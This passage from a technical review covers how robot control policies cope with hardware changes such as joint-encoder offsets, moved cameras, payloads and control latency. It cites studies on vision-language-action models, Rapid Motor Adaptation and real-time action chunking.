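Using changes in angle solves only half of the problem, because the offset remains in the joint readings that the policy receives. The team tested the other half with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a type of model that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and outputs movements. In the task, one arm picked up a test tube and handed it to the other arm, which inserted it into a rack. The team trained four versions on 100 demonstrations each, with fixed offsets added to the joint readings in some of them, and ran 30 trials per version on a real robot.

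| Training demonstrations | Successes in the handover and insertion |
|---|---|
| All with correct zeros | 19 of 30 |
| 25 correct, 75 with offsets | 20 of 30 |
| None correct, offsets that do not cancel out | 8 of 30 |
| None correct, offsets that average zero | 6 of 30 |

In the last row, a zero average again didn't help, because the offset was constant within each demonstration. Having a quarter of the data correct was enough to match the fully correct set. The team thinks the inconsistent joint readings led the model to use the images more.

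When the offset was on the robot that ran the policy, all 30 trials failed. Camera input evidently did not let this model compensate for the offset. The experiment covers one model and one task that requires precision, and a single failed condition doesn't show how small an offset would have to be to be harmless.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. It tested nine VLAs on LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, while changing the hardware of a simulated robot arm in eleven ways, at five levels of severity. Noise of up to 50 mm and 8 degrees in the hand position reported to the policy had almost no effect. At the middle level, average success was 93.1%, against 93.2% on the unchanged robot. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did no worse on one group of tasks even when the reported position was completely corrupted, which suggests that it locates the arm by sight.

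π0.5 was among the models that barely reacted to this noise. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including the tasks, the training and the use of simulation. But the noise in *LIBERO-RIG* was Gaussian and the Maniformer offset was constant, so the results fit the view that tolerance of noise says little about tolerance of bias.

Cui and colleagues also left the arm's own controller with correct readings. When they added the same noise to the controller's estimate, so that the arm itself moved wrongly, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47% at 2 cm of noise. A bad encoder zero affects both the policy and the joint controller, since they normally read the same encoder.

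### When the camera has moved

Correcting by sight relies on the camera being where it was in training. If the camera turns by one degree, everything it shows at 0.7 m shifts by about 12 mm. The gripper and the object shift together, so the gap between them still looks right, but directions in the image no longer match the same directions of the arm. After a 10-degree twist about the viewing axis, a movement that looks straight in the image is 10 degrees off for the arm.

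Here are the results for four of the models that Cui and colleagues tested, averaged over the severity levels:

| Change to the robot | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 74% | 59% | 79% | 30% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted on its mount | 67% | 73% | 72% | 82% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration rotated | 75% | 67% | 66% | 97% |
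| Noise in the reported hand position | 97% | 96% | 97% | 93% |

Of the four policies, X-VLA was the most sensitive to a moved scene camera but was barely affected by a wrong camera-to-arm calibration, which sent every movement off at an angle. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that it tolerated the wrong calibration because it outputs absolute hand positions, while a policy that outputs changes in position can accumulate errors. The geometry supports this. If each movement is off by 25 degrees, a movement meant to cover the whole distance to the goal ends with 43% of that distance remaining. A second movement towards the same goal leaves 19% of the original distance, and a third leaves 8%.

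This is compatible with the Maniformer team's case for commanding changes in position, because the two concern different errors. Absolute goals help when the robot measures its position correctly but moves wrongly, while commanded changes help when its movements are correct but its position readings are wrong. The choice therefore depends on whether engineers expect the robot to lose calibration in its movement or in its position sensing.

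Other studies report large losses from moved cameras too:

- In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which changes cameras, lighting and other conditions in the same simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of the trials with changed cameras and OpenVLA-OFT in 56.4%.
- *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that scored 69.7% over all the changes in that benchmark, but 9.8% when the camera had moved.
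- On a real robot, *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT lost more than 20% of its performance from a new camera position.
- *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with a camera position absent from training. A policy trained on several other views hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 trials, and the paper's own method in 14. With the easier task of moving a laptop lid, its method succeeded in all 30.

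Most of these figures are for a camera moved to a new place, and a loose bracket moves a camera much less. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the camera tests in *LIBERO-Plus* move the camera around the scene by up to 75 degrees, and it proposes smaller steps of 2, 5 and 10 cm, with rotations of 3, 5 and 10 degrees. The mildest level in *LIBERO-RIG* twists the wrist camera by 1 degree and shifts it by 2 mm. Across all eleven changes, success at that level fell only from 93.2% to 91.4%.

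Real camera mounts can be further off than that. *OmniCalib* (Lu, Lan et al., 2026) measured three cameras on one humanoid and found them 6 to 11 mm and 0.9 to 1.7 degrees off from the design files. Such an error does no harm to a policy trained on that robot's own recordings, as long as it stays the same. It matters if training used the design files or another robot's recordings, or if the mount has moved since.

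### Remedies and their costs

The easiest protection is to check the robot's calibration before it starts work. The Maniformer team recommends recording which calibration each robot had when it collected data, comparing its joint readings with the expected ones in a standard pose, and correcting each joint's zero. This takes little time but requires a pose with known true joint angles, such as one set by a jig or a mechanical stop. Old demonstrations recorded with other zeros can stay in the training set if part of the set matches the robot that will run the policy.

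Robots can also recalibrate themselves. Lu and colleagues have a humanoid keep both feet planted while it squats, lunges to each side and squats with its feet wide apart. The position of one foot relative to the other can't change during these movements. If the joint angles imply that it does, the encoder zeros are wrong, and a search finds the offsets that make the computed position constant. The method needs only the encoders and an inertial sensor in the pelvis. On recordings not used for the fit, the typical difference in computed height between the two feet fell from 4.3 to 2.2 mm on one robot and from 8.0 to 1.4 mm on another.

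The method can't estimate every joint separately. The hip, knee and ankle pitch about nearly parallel axes, so adding a degree at the knee and removing one at the ankle leaves the sole at the same angle. To split the total between the joints, the researchers have the robot stand with straight knees for about five seconds and use that pose to set the knee's zero. In a test on one robot, moving the assumed knee zero by 2 degrees changed the estimates for single joints by up to 1.9 degrees but their sum by less than 0.01 degrees. Across three repeated calibrations, the estimate for one hip had a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, or about 6 mm at the foot. The method also needs a flat floor, and a tilted inertial sensor biases the result.

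*OmniCalib* moves the arms in front of a depth camera in the chest and fits the measured surface to the design model. This gives the zero positions of all 14 arm joints and the camera's position and orientation without printed markers. The method recovered deliberately added offsets to within 0.01 degrees. The camera estimate is less certain, because a separate calibration with markers differed from it by 7 mm and 1 degree, about as much as the correction itself.

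A robot can estimate some sensor biases during operation. When it stands still, its true turning rate is zero, so the average gyroscope reading is the bias. The robot must pause for this, and the estimate goes out of date as the sensor warms up. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* avoids the pause by training a simpler model to imitate the policy. It uses this model to find which sensor is contributing abnormally to the commands, then repairs that input while the original policy keeps control. But an unusual reading may be correct. A push that turns the robot also makes the gyroscope reading jump, and removing that jump would hide the push from the policy.

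Training with randomized offsets prepares the policy for calibration errors in advance. The simulator draws an offset for each joint and holds it for the whole episode, so it acts as a bias rather than noise. Shehata used a range of 0.02 rad, and *ADAPT* (2026) also randomizes encoder bias for a walking G1. None of these projects measured the effect of the joint offsets alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) isolated a constant bias in terrain height readings, and leaving it out of training lowered the reward only slightly. But that comparison took place in simulation, where Shehata's drift-trained policy had also looked worse than it proved to be. The drifting errors had made the simulated dancer stray by half a metre.

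Training on several views helps when a camera has moved, though 14 successes in 30 with the headphones is still poor. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that a policy built for changeable camera positions lost 0.8 percentage points at unseen positions in simulation, while π0.5 lost 16, with both using four cameras. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* has the policy predict movements relative to the camera, which made it more robust to a new viewpoint. The arm still needs commands in its own coordinates, so somebody has to measure where the camera is after each move.

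Visual training doesn't carry over to errors that the images don't show. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was also trained on altered images. It scored 79% against OpenVLA-OFT's 59% when the scene camera was moved, but did no better when the camera-to-arm calibration was rotated.

Redundant sensors are the most general protection, because a second measurement can reveal an error in the first. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk without an inertial sensor. The policy estimated the slope of the ground from the joint encoders, and the robot recovered from pushes, though less reliably than with the sensor. A policy that also lacked its own previous commands failed to recover, probably because the gap between commanded and measured angles indicates the torque in each joint, and so how the feet are loaded. A joint offset or a weak motor would also change that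 gap, so a robot that has lost its inertial sensor depends more on the calibration of its joints.

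## Payload changes and policies that infer their own load

A payload can make a policy's commands produce the wrong movement even when every motor and sensor works properly. It is part of the robot's hardware state when it moves with the robot and the joints have to carry it. A pack bolted to the back, a heavier gripper and a tool in the hand all qualify because they change the mass and centre of mass of the body the policy controls. The shape and slipperiness of an object the robot is about to grasp are part of the surroundings, like the height of a stair.

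A full mug on a table is part of the scene, and a policy could guess its weight from its appearance. Once the mug is in the gripper, it loads the arm just as a heavier gripper would. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested in simulation whether vision-language-action models make that guess. Containers were given the mass of realistic contents, which raised one mug from 16.5 to 186.1 g, and the instruction or the image indicated the change. Most of the six models lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the original, and success fell. Three moved differently, but they were reacting to the new words or pixels rather than to the mass.

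### What a load does to the joints

Take a single joint that holds a limb out horizontally, and ignore friction. The torque it needs is

τ = (I + m L²) a + G + m g L

I is the limb's own inertia, a is the joint's acceleration, and G is the torque that holds up the unloaded limb. The load has mass m and sits at distance L from the joint, and g is 9.81 m/s². The load raises the torque needed at rest in proportion to L, and the inertia in proportion to L².

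A 0.5 kg tool at the end of a 0.7 m arm adds 3.4 N·m at the shoulder. With a gain of 2,000 N·m per radian, the hand sags by about 1 mm, too little to affect most tasks. With a gain of 40, it sags by 6 cm.

A payload raises the torque a legged robot's knees need at every step. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a Unitree Go2 that weighs 15.7 kg with its battery. When it trots, two legs support it at a time, each carrying about 77 N. If the foot is 13 cm from the knee horizontally, the knee needs 10 N·m, as in the earlier examples, and with a gain of 40 it rests 0.25 radians from its target. A 5 kg pack on the middle of the back raises the torque to 13.2 N·m and the distance from the target to 0.33 radians. If the policy keeps sending the old target, the knee sinks by almost 5 degrees. Li and colleagues use a gain of 20, which would double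 the extra sag. The knee also produces 74% more heat, which helps explain why loaded robots overheated so early in the tests described above.

The position of the pack also matters. If the robot stands still with its front and rear feet 40 cm apart and the pack sits 10 cm behind the middle, each rear leg carries 48% more than without the pack, and each front leg 16% more. A pack 15 cm above the trunk's centre also adds about 0.11 kg·m² to the trunk's resistance to rolling and pulls the trunk further over whenever the robot leans.

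### Why one observation is not enough

A camera shows the same arm in the same pose whether or not the arm is carrying extra weight. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) pulled the simulated hand down with 30 N, roughly the weight of 3 kg, in the LIBERO tabletop tasks without changing the cameras. The success rate of Cosmos-Policy, a model that generates future video frames along with its actions, fell from 98% to 9% on one group of tasks. Such a policy issues a series of commands before it receives another image, so it acts on the first image without any evidence of the load.

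Adding loaded robots to the training data doesn't remove the ambiguity, and neither does training on both strong and weak knees. If half the simulated robots carry the 5 kg pack, the policy must use a compromise margin of about 0.29 radians at the knee, which is too small for the loaded robots and too large for the others.

A walking policy can partly infer its payload from the gap between commanded and measured joint angles. But a large gap at one moment can also come from a hard landing or a push. A payload is still there several steps later, so the policy can infer more from a short history of observations and commands than from a single moment.

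### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Most later work builds on the method that Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation). They trained it entirely in simulation for the Unitree A1, which weighs 12 kg.

Training has two phases. In the first, the policy gets information that no real robot has. The simulator supplies 17 numbers: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction of the ground and the local terrain height. A small network, the encoder, compresses them into a code of eight numbers, z. The policy then chooses its action from the robot's current state x, its previous action and the code:

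a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder's code comes to hold the information about the body and the ground that helps the policy choose actions.

The second phase replaces the encoder with a second network, the adaptation module, which estimates the code from the last 50 states and actions, covering half a second. This is possible because a heavier robot moves differently under the same commands. The module is trained to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the true code, which the simulator can calculate. Kumar and colleagues had the simulated robots walk using the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, and recorded the correct code alongside. If the robots had always used the true code, the training data would have contained only good walking.

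On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the adaptation module, which runs 10 times a second. This works because the load changes far more slowly than the joint angles.

Training payloads ranged from 0 to 6 kg. On hardware, the A1 walked 3 m with up to 12 kg on its back, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials. Under the manufacturer's controller, performance started to degrade at 8 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell but failed to move forward with more than 8 kg. When someone threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot during a run, the trunk dipped and then recovered, the knee torque settled at a higher level, and two numbers in the estimated code jumped and stayed changed.

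These tests are short. At 0.35 m/s, the highest speed rewarded in training, 3 m takes about nine seconds, whereas Qian and colleagues needed about seven minutes to overheat an A1 carrying 3 kg. The manufacturer rates the A1 for 5 kg, so loading it with 12 kg would be misuse in ISO's sense, even if the policy works well at that load.

### Loaded quadrupeds and humanoids since then

Li and colleagues had the second network estimate physical quantities, including the trunk's extra mass, instead of a code. It estimates them from the last 0.4 seconds of motion. The policy trained with the trunk between 3 kg lighter and 7 kg heavier than normal. On the real Go2, they placed one or two 2.5 kg battery packs on the trunk. The policy responded by lowering the trunk and keeping the feet on the ground longer, which probably heats the knees more.

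Humanoids usually carry loads in their hands. In *SplitAdapter*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 pick up a box, carry it to a goal and put it down, with boxes of 2, 4 and 6 kg and surfaces at three heights. They froze a box-carrying policy and added networks that use the last 50 observations to estimate the box's mass and whether the robot is holding it. Box masses in training ranged from 0.5 to 5 kg.

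| Real robot and load | Load range in training | Successes without load estimate | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 2.5 kg on trunk (Li and colleagues) | −3 to +7 kg | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Go2, 5 kg on trunk | same | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| G1, 2 kg box (Kang and colleagues) | 0.5 to 5 kg | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| G1, 4 kg box | same | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| G1, 6 kg box | same | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

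Both robots did better with the estimate, although half the Go2's trials with 5 kg still failed, on flat ground and well inside the training range. The G1 baseline simply lacked the estimate, whereas Li and colleagues compared their method with a policy that takes the trunk mass as an input and was incorrectly given the standard Go2's mass, a greater handicap than having no mass input. The G1 tests also relied on an external motion-capture system, which a warehouse would not have, to track the positions of the robot and the box.

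Loads can also move. In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a Go2 to carry objects that slide or roll on its back, such as a heavy ball in a crate. Their estimator outputs the load's position, velocity, mass and friction from the last 0.3 seconds of data. In simulation, when a slippery 7 kg box landed on the standing robot, the robot's sideways tilt settled with the estimator but swung further and further under two policies without one. The estimator gave no clear advantage on slopes. On hardware, the Go2 crossed a soft step with a 4 kg lead ball and stood under falling balls of up to 6 kg, but Chang and colleagues give no success counts for these trials.

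### Arms with an unknown load

An arm with a new tool may start its task from rest, with no recent motion to learn from. Liu and colleagues have the arm move for 30 control steps before each task. It pushes along or around one axis at a time, two steps one way and two steps back. The commands for each axis add up to zero, so an unloaded arm ends nearly where it began. Any remaining displacement indicates a constant force, such as the weight of a load, while the size of each response shows how strongly the arm responds to commands. A formula converts these measurements into corrections, which software applies to every later command without retraining the policy.

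Across simulated changes in stiffness, load and delay, the method raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 61.0% to 89.7% on the same group of tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 63.5% to 89.0%. It treats the load as a steady push, so it ignores the added inertia, and it can't account for an object the arm picks up after the test movement.

### Randomizing, inferring or measuring

Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between inference and plain randomization, in a simulator that changed payload, motor strength, friction and other parameters during each run. RMA, which infers its code, succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained over the same range without a code and 76.2% for one given the true code. Inference therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing the true code, though randomization alone still succeeded in more than half the trials. The randomized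 policy had a conservative gait, as policies trained over wide ranges usually do.

Some robots carry heavy loads without explicitly estimating their weight. *HEFT* (2026) trained a single policy for the L7, a full-size humanoid, on payloads up to a limit that depended on the movement. The robot then walked and squatted with a 24 kg kettlebell. The humanoid policy in *Ctrl-F* (2026) has no input for mass or force, but it receives the object's position. When the object's mass changed mid-task and the object started to drift, the policy adjusted its commanded force in the right direction every time. Training with masses that changed mid-task made no difference to this ability. Position feedback may therefore be enough for loads the robot can see.

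It is less settled whether a robot should estimate its mass explicitly. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation, a version that estimated the 17 physical numbers instead of the code succeeded in only 56.5% of trials, less than plain randomization. They conclude that explicit estimates are difficult and unnecessary. Li and colleagues found in simulation that explicit estimates and a learned code both came close to a policy that knew the true values. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues' recordings varied only the trunk mass and the joints' range of motion, which are much easier to tell apart than a load and twelve motor strengths.

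Measuring the load directly avoids part of the problem. A technician can weigh a pack and enter the number, which Li and colleagues' policy could use because it takes the trunk mass as an input. *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) has a UR5e industrial arm estimate the mass it holds and correct the sag of its hand. A stiffer arm would also sag less, but it would yield less to gentle contact. *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a controller that adapts its equations of motion to the load instead of a learned policy, and tests it on hardware with 7 and 10 kg. These approaches suit loads that stay in place. A weighed mass is wrong as soon as someone removes the pack, and it doesn't include the pack's position.

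### When the motion or the training range falls short

An estimator can only use information from the robot's recent motion. A robot standing still can sense the weight of its pack through its joints, but it can't sense how much the pack resists turning until it turns, which may be too late on a narrow ledge. Liu and colleagues' test movement solves this for an arm with free space around it. Nobody in this group of studies tried the equivalent on a walking robot, though a few squats and leans before it sets off would be a natural candidate.

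The evidence on loads beyond the training range is mixed. The A1 carried twice its training maximum, and the G1 handled boxes one kilogram over its own. Both tests took place indoors and required little speed. *TACT-ful* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to yield to external forces and compared it with a baseline on rough terrain. With 15 kg at the pelvis, it succeeded in 50% of trials and the baseline in 38%. With 20 kg, the rates were 37% and 35%, and the researchers attribute the smaller advantage to the load being near the edge of the training range. Randomization has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that a policy trained on varied dynamics did worse than the original policy when they changed something the training had not varied.

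### A heavy load or a weak motor

Extra weight and weak motors both make a robot sink, and moving does not automatically separate them. Consider a robot of mass M whose legs push its body upwards. With a load m and healthy motors, the requested force F produces an upward acceleration a according to

F = (M + m)(g + a)

Without the load, but with motors that deliver only a fraction κ of the request,

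κF = M(g + a)

A robot of mass M carrying a payload of mass m moves up and down exactly like an unloaded one whose motors deliver a fraction κ = M / (M + m) of the requested torque. For a Go2 with a 5 kg pack, κ is 0.76. If hot magnets reduce motor torque by 6%, an unloaded Go2 seems to weigh 16.7 kg, as if it were carrying a 1 kg pack.

Other movements distinguish a payload from weak motors. A pack on the trunk barely affects a leg in the air, whereas a weak motor swings that leg more slowly. An estimator can learn to use this difference only if both payload and motor strength vary in its training. In Li and colleagues' recordings, only trunk mass made the robot sink below its commanded position, so their network would probably estimate a payload when the motors were weak. Qian and colleagues varied both payload, up to 4 kg, and motor strength, by 20%, so their network was at least trained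 on both causes.

Kumar and colleagues argue that confusing two causes often does no harm. If both have the same effect on the robot's movement, they call for the same commands, and the code only has to produce the right action. This is true for the next few steps but not over a longer stretch, because motors can keep pushing harder only if they are cool.

Kang and colleagues designed their network to separate the causes. One branch predicts how the box will move, the other predicts how the robot will move, and a training penalty discourages each from carrying the other's information. In simulation, the full version succeeded in 86 of 90 trials, against 75 for an existing method with a single code and 81 for their own network without the split. The gap between 86 and 81 is small enough to be chance. They did not test the robot with weakened motors, so the results show better carrying but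 not whether the network identifies the cause correctly.

A hand resting on a robot arm pulls it down just as a heavier tool would, and a controller that treated this as added weight would push back against the person. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) distinguishes human contact from payload on a Franka arm while it moves an unknown load. The controller corrects for the weight but keeps the arm compliant when someone pushes.

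A robot that already measures motor temperature could pass it to the load estimator, so that the estimator could account for heat, the most common cause of weak motors. None of these studies tried this.

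## Control latency

Control latency is the time between a change in the robot's state and the torque that responds to it. Even with cool motors, a full battery and no payload, a robot can fall if latency increases, because its policy is then responding to a state the robot is no longer in. The delay can be constant or vary between control steps. This variation, called jitter, causes problems of its own.

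### Where the time goes

A sensor reading passes through five stages before it affects a joint. The sensor takes the measurement and software filters it. A bus or network carries it to the computer. The policy turns it into a command, a step called inference. The joint controller picks up the command in its next cycle. The motor then builds up torque, which takes longer if the joint contains a spring.

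Inference takes almost no time for small walking policies. The network Hwangbo and colleagues ran on ANYmal needs 25 microseconds, about 1% of one cycle of a 400 Hz joint controller. In vision-language-action models (VLAs), inference is the largest source of latency. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports 76 ms for π0.5, plus 10 to 20 ms because the model ran on a separate computer on the local network.

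*Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes a robot that returns balls with an industrial arm mounted on two linear actuators. Its researchers logged timestamps throughout the software to measure how long each component took:

| Component | Mean delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball position from the cameras | 40 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Joint readings from the arm | 29 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Position readings from the linear actuators | 33 ms | 9.0 ms |
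| Commands to the arm | 71 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Commands to the linear actuators | 64.5 ms | 11.5 ms |

The arm therefore responds to a change in the ball's path after about 111 ms, more than a quarter of the 0.4 seconds that an amateur's shot takes to cross the table. Faster cameras would not help much, since the current ones add less than a millisecond and most of the delay comes after the policy has decided. The spread is less certain than the means, because *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figures for the same kind of robot but labels the last column as variance, which would make the standard deviations only about 3 ms.

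### Why latency is a hardware state

The same policy on the same robot can have a different delay from one day to the next. A hot processor lowers its clock speed, so inference takes longer. Messages wait longer when more sensors share a bus. A wireless link slows down as the robot walks away from the access point. A delay that makes the robot fall is a triggering condition rather than a fault, as long as each part stays within its specified limits.

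A small slowdown can cause a large delay if camera frames arrive faster than the software can process them. The table-tennis cameras deliver a frame every 8 ms. Suppose the software needs 7 ms to find the ball in each frame. If heat slows the processor by a fifth, it needs 8.75 ms, and the delay grows by 0.75 ms with each frame. After one second, the ball positions are about 86 ms further behind, and the delay keeps growing until the software drops frames.

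Network delays vary more than processing times. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) timed a small VLA on a single graphics card. It took 405 ms on average to produce a set of actions, and 95% of runs finished within 2.5 ms of that average. Agouzoul expects the delay in a working robot to vary with network traffic, other programs on the card and the complexity of the input.

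Agouzoul also lists delays for π0, a predecessor of π0.5, estimated with a theoretical performance model. They range from 3 ms on a data-centre card beside the robot to 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. These estimates look optimistic, because the one for a consumer card, the RTX 4090, is 31 ms, whereas Black and colleagues cite 46 ms on the same card for only the first part of π0's computation.

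### What a delay does to a feedback loop

A delay T shifts an oscillation of angular frequency ω by a phase of

φ = ω T

A delay causes a phase lag proportional to frequency, so a delay that hardly affects slow movements can disrupt fast corrections. At 50 rad/s, about eight oscillations a second, a 10 ms delay causes a lag of 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. Even a policy with instant inference adds some lag. At 50 Hz, it holds each command for 20 ms, so the command is on average 10 ms old while it acts.

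The lag matters because it turns damping into its opposite. Suppose a joint oscillates about its target and the PD controller acts on readings that are T old. Splitting the delayed torque into the part that follows the joint's position and the part that opposes its speed gives an effective damping of

K_eff = Kd cos(ωT) − (Kp / ω) sin(ωT)

With Kp = 40 and Kd = 1, gains that researchers have used on the Go2, a 10 ms delay cuts the damping of a 50 rad/s oscillation from 1 to about 0.49. Beyond about 18 ms the damping becomes negative, and the controller adds energy to the oscillation, which grows unless joint friction absorbs that energy. Running the PD law in or near the motor drive keeps this delay short, but the policy's outer loop still has the full latency.

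Balance sets another limit. Treat a balancing robot as a point mass on a massless leg of length l. Near the upright position, gravity accelerates the lean angle θ according to

θ̈ = (g / l) θ

The solution has a part that grows as e^(λt), where λ = √(g / l). After a disturbance, this part of the error grows by a factor of e^(λT) during the latency T, before any corrective torque arrives. For l = 0.3 m, λ is 5.7 per second, so the factor is 1.12 after 20 ms and 1.41 after 60 ms.

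Suppose a robot can catch itself if the growing part of the error, measured at the body, is below 30 mm. If a push leaves this error at 25 mm, the robot can recover if it responds after 20 ms, when the error has reached 28 mm, but not after 60 ms, when it has reached 35 mm. Taller robots fall more slowly. With the centre of mass 0.8 m up, as on a humanoid, the error grows by a factor of only 1.23 in 60 ms.

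### When the current observation is not enough

Reinforcement learning normally treats control as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Delay breaks this assumption. If observations arrive d steps late, the policy receives the state from d steps ago, which does not include the effects of the d commands it has sent since.

When a humanoid with a 50 Hz policy and a 60 ms delay leans forward, the policy sends three corrections before the effect of the first shows up in the readings. If the policy receives only the latest reading, each of the three is a full correction for the original lean, and the robot tips backwards.

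Adding the recent actions to the input repairs this. The extended state is

x_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

where s is the robot's state and a an action. The last known state and everything commanded since then determine the present state, apart from random disturbances, so the process is Markov again and standard training algorithms apply. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, calls this state augmentation. The survey's other families of methods include recurrent networks, which keep their own memory, and predictors, which estimate the present state explicitly.

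The 48-number observation vector described at the beginning contains one previous action, which is enough for a constant delay of one step (20 ms at 50 Hz) but not three. With jitter, even a longer list of actions is ambiguous because it doesn't show how many of them have already taken effect, so the policy also needs the age of each reading.

Giving a policy a list of its recent actions does not guarantee that it will learn to use them well. In *DiAReL*, Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) trained a KUKA arm to reach a target with two joints and hold still there, with a random delay of up to 0.3 seconds in each episode. Adding the list raised the number of inputs from 5 to 35. Within the limit of ten million training steps, policies with the list learned more slowly than policies without it and did worse on distance to the target, speed and steadiness.

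The larger input was not the only cause, because policies that received 30 estimated disturbances instead of the actions held the arm steadiest. When the researchers removed every disturbance except delay, a simple controller without any learning beat all the trained policies. The task was slow, so the results are weaker evidence about a robot that has to keep its balance.

### Simulated latency in walking and table tennis

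Most of the evidence that walking policies need simulated latency is from 2018 to 2020. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that their policies trained with idealised or hand-tuned actuator models fell immediately because delays were missing. The hand-tuned model included several delays based on measurements, but no single delay fitted a robot with ANYmal's springs. Their comparison changed other things besides latency, and it doesn't show how much delay a walking policy tolerates.

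The table-tennis robot experiment is a cleaner test. For each of several latency settings, the researchers trained ten policies in simulation and kept those that reached at least 97.5% of the maximum reward. They tested each of these on 150 real balls, giving one point for touching the ball and another for returning it to the far side.

| Latency in training, relative to the measured values | Average score on the real robot (maximum 2.0) |
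|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 0%, 20% or 150% | very poor |

Too much simulated latency did as much harm as too little, probably because the policies learned to swing early. One policy trained without latency still scored 1.54, so a single good result on hardware does not prove that a simulator's delays are right. On the related robot, Abeyruwan and colleagues found that transfer failed completely without simulated latency.

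The same researchers trained a robot to catch a thrown ball, and on this task the policies trained with 150% latency did as well as those trained with 100%. They looked into the difference and found that someone had entered the wrong latency in the configuration file. The true value was close to the 150% setting, so the training range was wrong even though the hardware had not changed.

The table-tennis policies tolerated extra delay in the ball's position far better. When the researchers artificially delayed the camera data, scores stayed level until the delay reached 150 ms, then fell sharply as the robot began to swing too late. They think the policies were robust because the software stores each reading with the time it was measured, then interpolates or extrapolates all the readings to the time of the control step.

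Extrapolation also aligns readings of different ages. The ball's position arrives 11 ms older than the arm's, and in that time a ball that crosses the table in 0.4 seconds travels about 7 cm. Extrapolation works well for a ball in flight because its path is predictable, but it cannot account for changes after the last reading. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), which describes a later robot that plays at amateur level, still lists latency as a limit on the robot's reaction to fast balls.

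### How large models hide slow inference

A VLA that needs 100 ms per inference could issue only ten commands a second if each inference produced one command. Such models therefore predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk. π0.5 predicts 50 actions for a robot that executes one every 20 ms, so each chunk covers one second. The robot typically executes about half of them before the model predicts a new chunk from a new observation.

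In synchronous execution the robot stops while the model computes. For an arm that holds its position, stopping is safe, but it wastes time and changes the motion from what the model saw in its training data. In asynchronous execution the model starts on the next chunk while the robot is still working through the last one. The inference delay, counted in control steps, is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where δ is the time inference takes and Δt the control period. When the new chunk arrives, its first d actions are out of date, so the robot skips them.

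The remaining actions are based on a stale observation. With d = 6 and 25 actions executed from each chunk, the last action runs 30 steps, or 600 ms, after the image the model used to predict it. By then, an object on a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 m/s has travelled 12 cm.

The old and new chunks may also be incompatible. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one passes below it. Both paths are good, but switching between them requires a violent acceleration, and averaging them sends the arm towards the obstacle.

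Their method, real-time chunking (RTC), makes each new chunk continue the old one. It applies the idea of the extended state, because the d actions that the robot will execute during inference are already known. π0.5 generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps. At each step, RTC pulls the new chunk towards the old one with a weight for each action i, counted from zero:

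- W_i = 1 for i < d, the actions that the robot will certainly execute;
- W_i = c_i (e^{c_i} − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, with c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1);
- W_i = 0 for the last s actions, which have no counterpart in the old chunk.

Real-time chunking (RTC) steers each action in a new chunk toward the matching action in the previous chunk, with a weight that falls for later actions. For a chunk length of H = 50 actions, s = 25 actions executed from each chunk and a delay of d = 6 control steps, the weight is 1 for the first six actions, 0.88 for the seventh and 0.19 for the sixteenth. This gradual decline lets the new chunk respond to what the camera now shows. RTC needs no retraining, but the extra calculation raises the model's latency from 76 to 97 ms. To allow for jitter, RTC uses the longest recent delay as its estimate of the next one.

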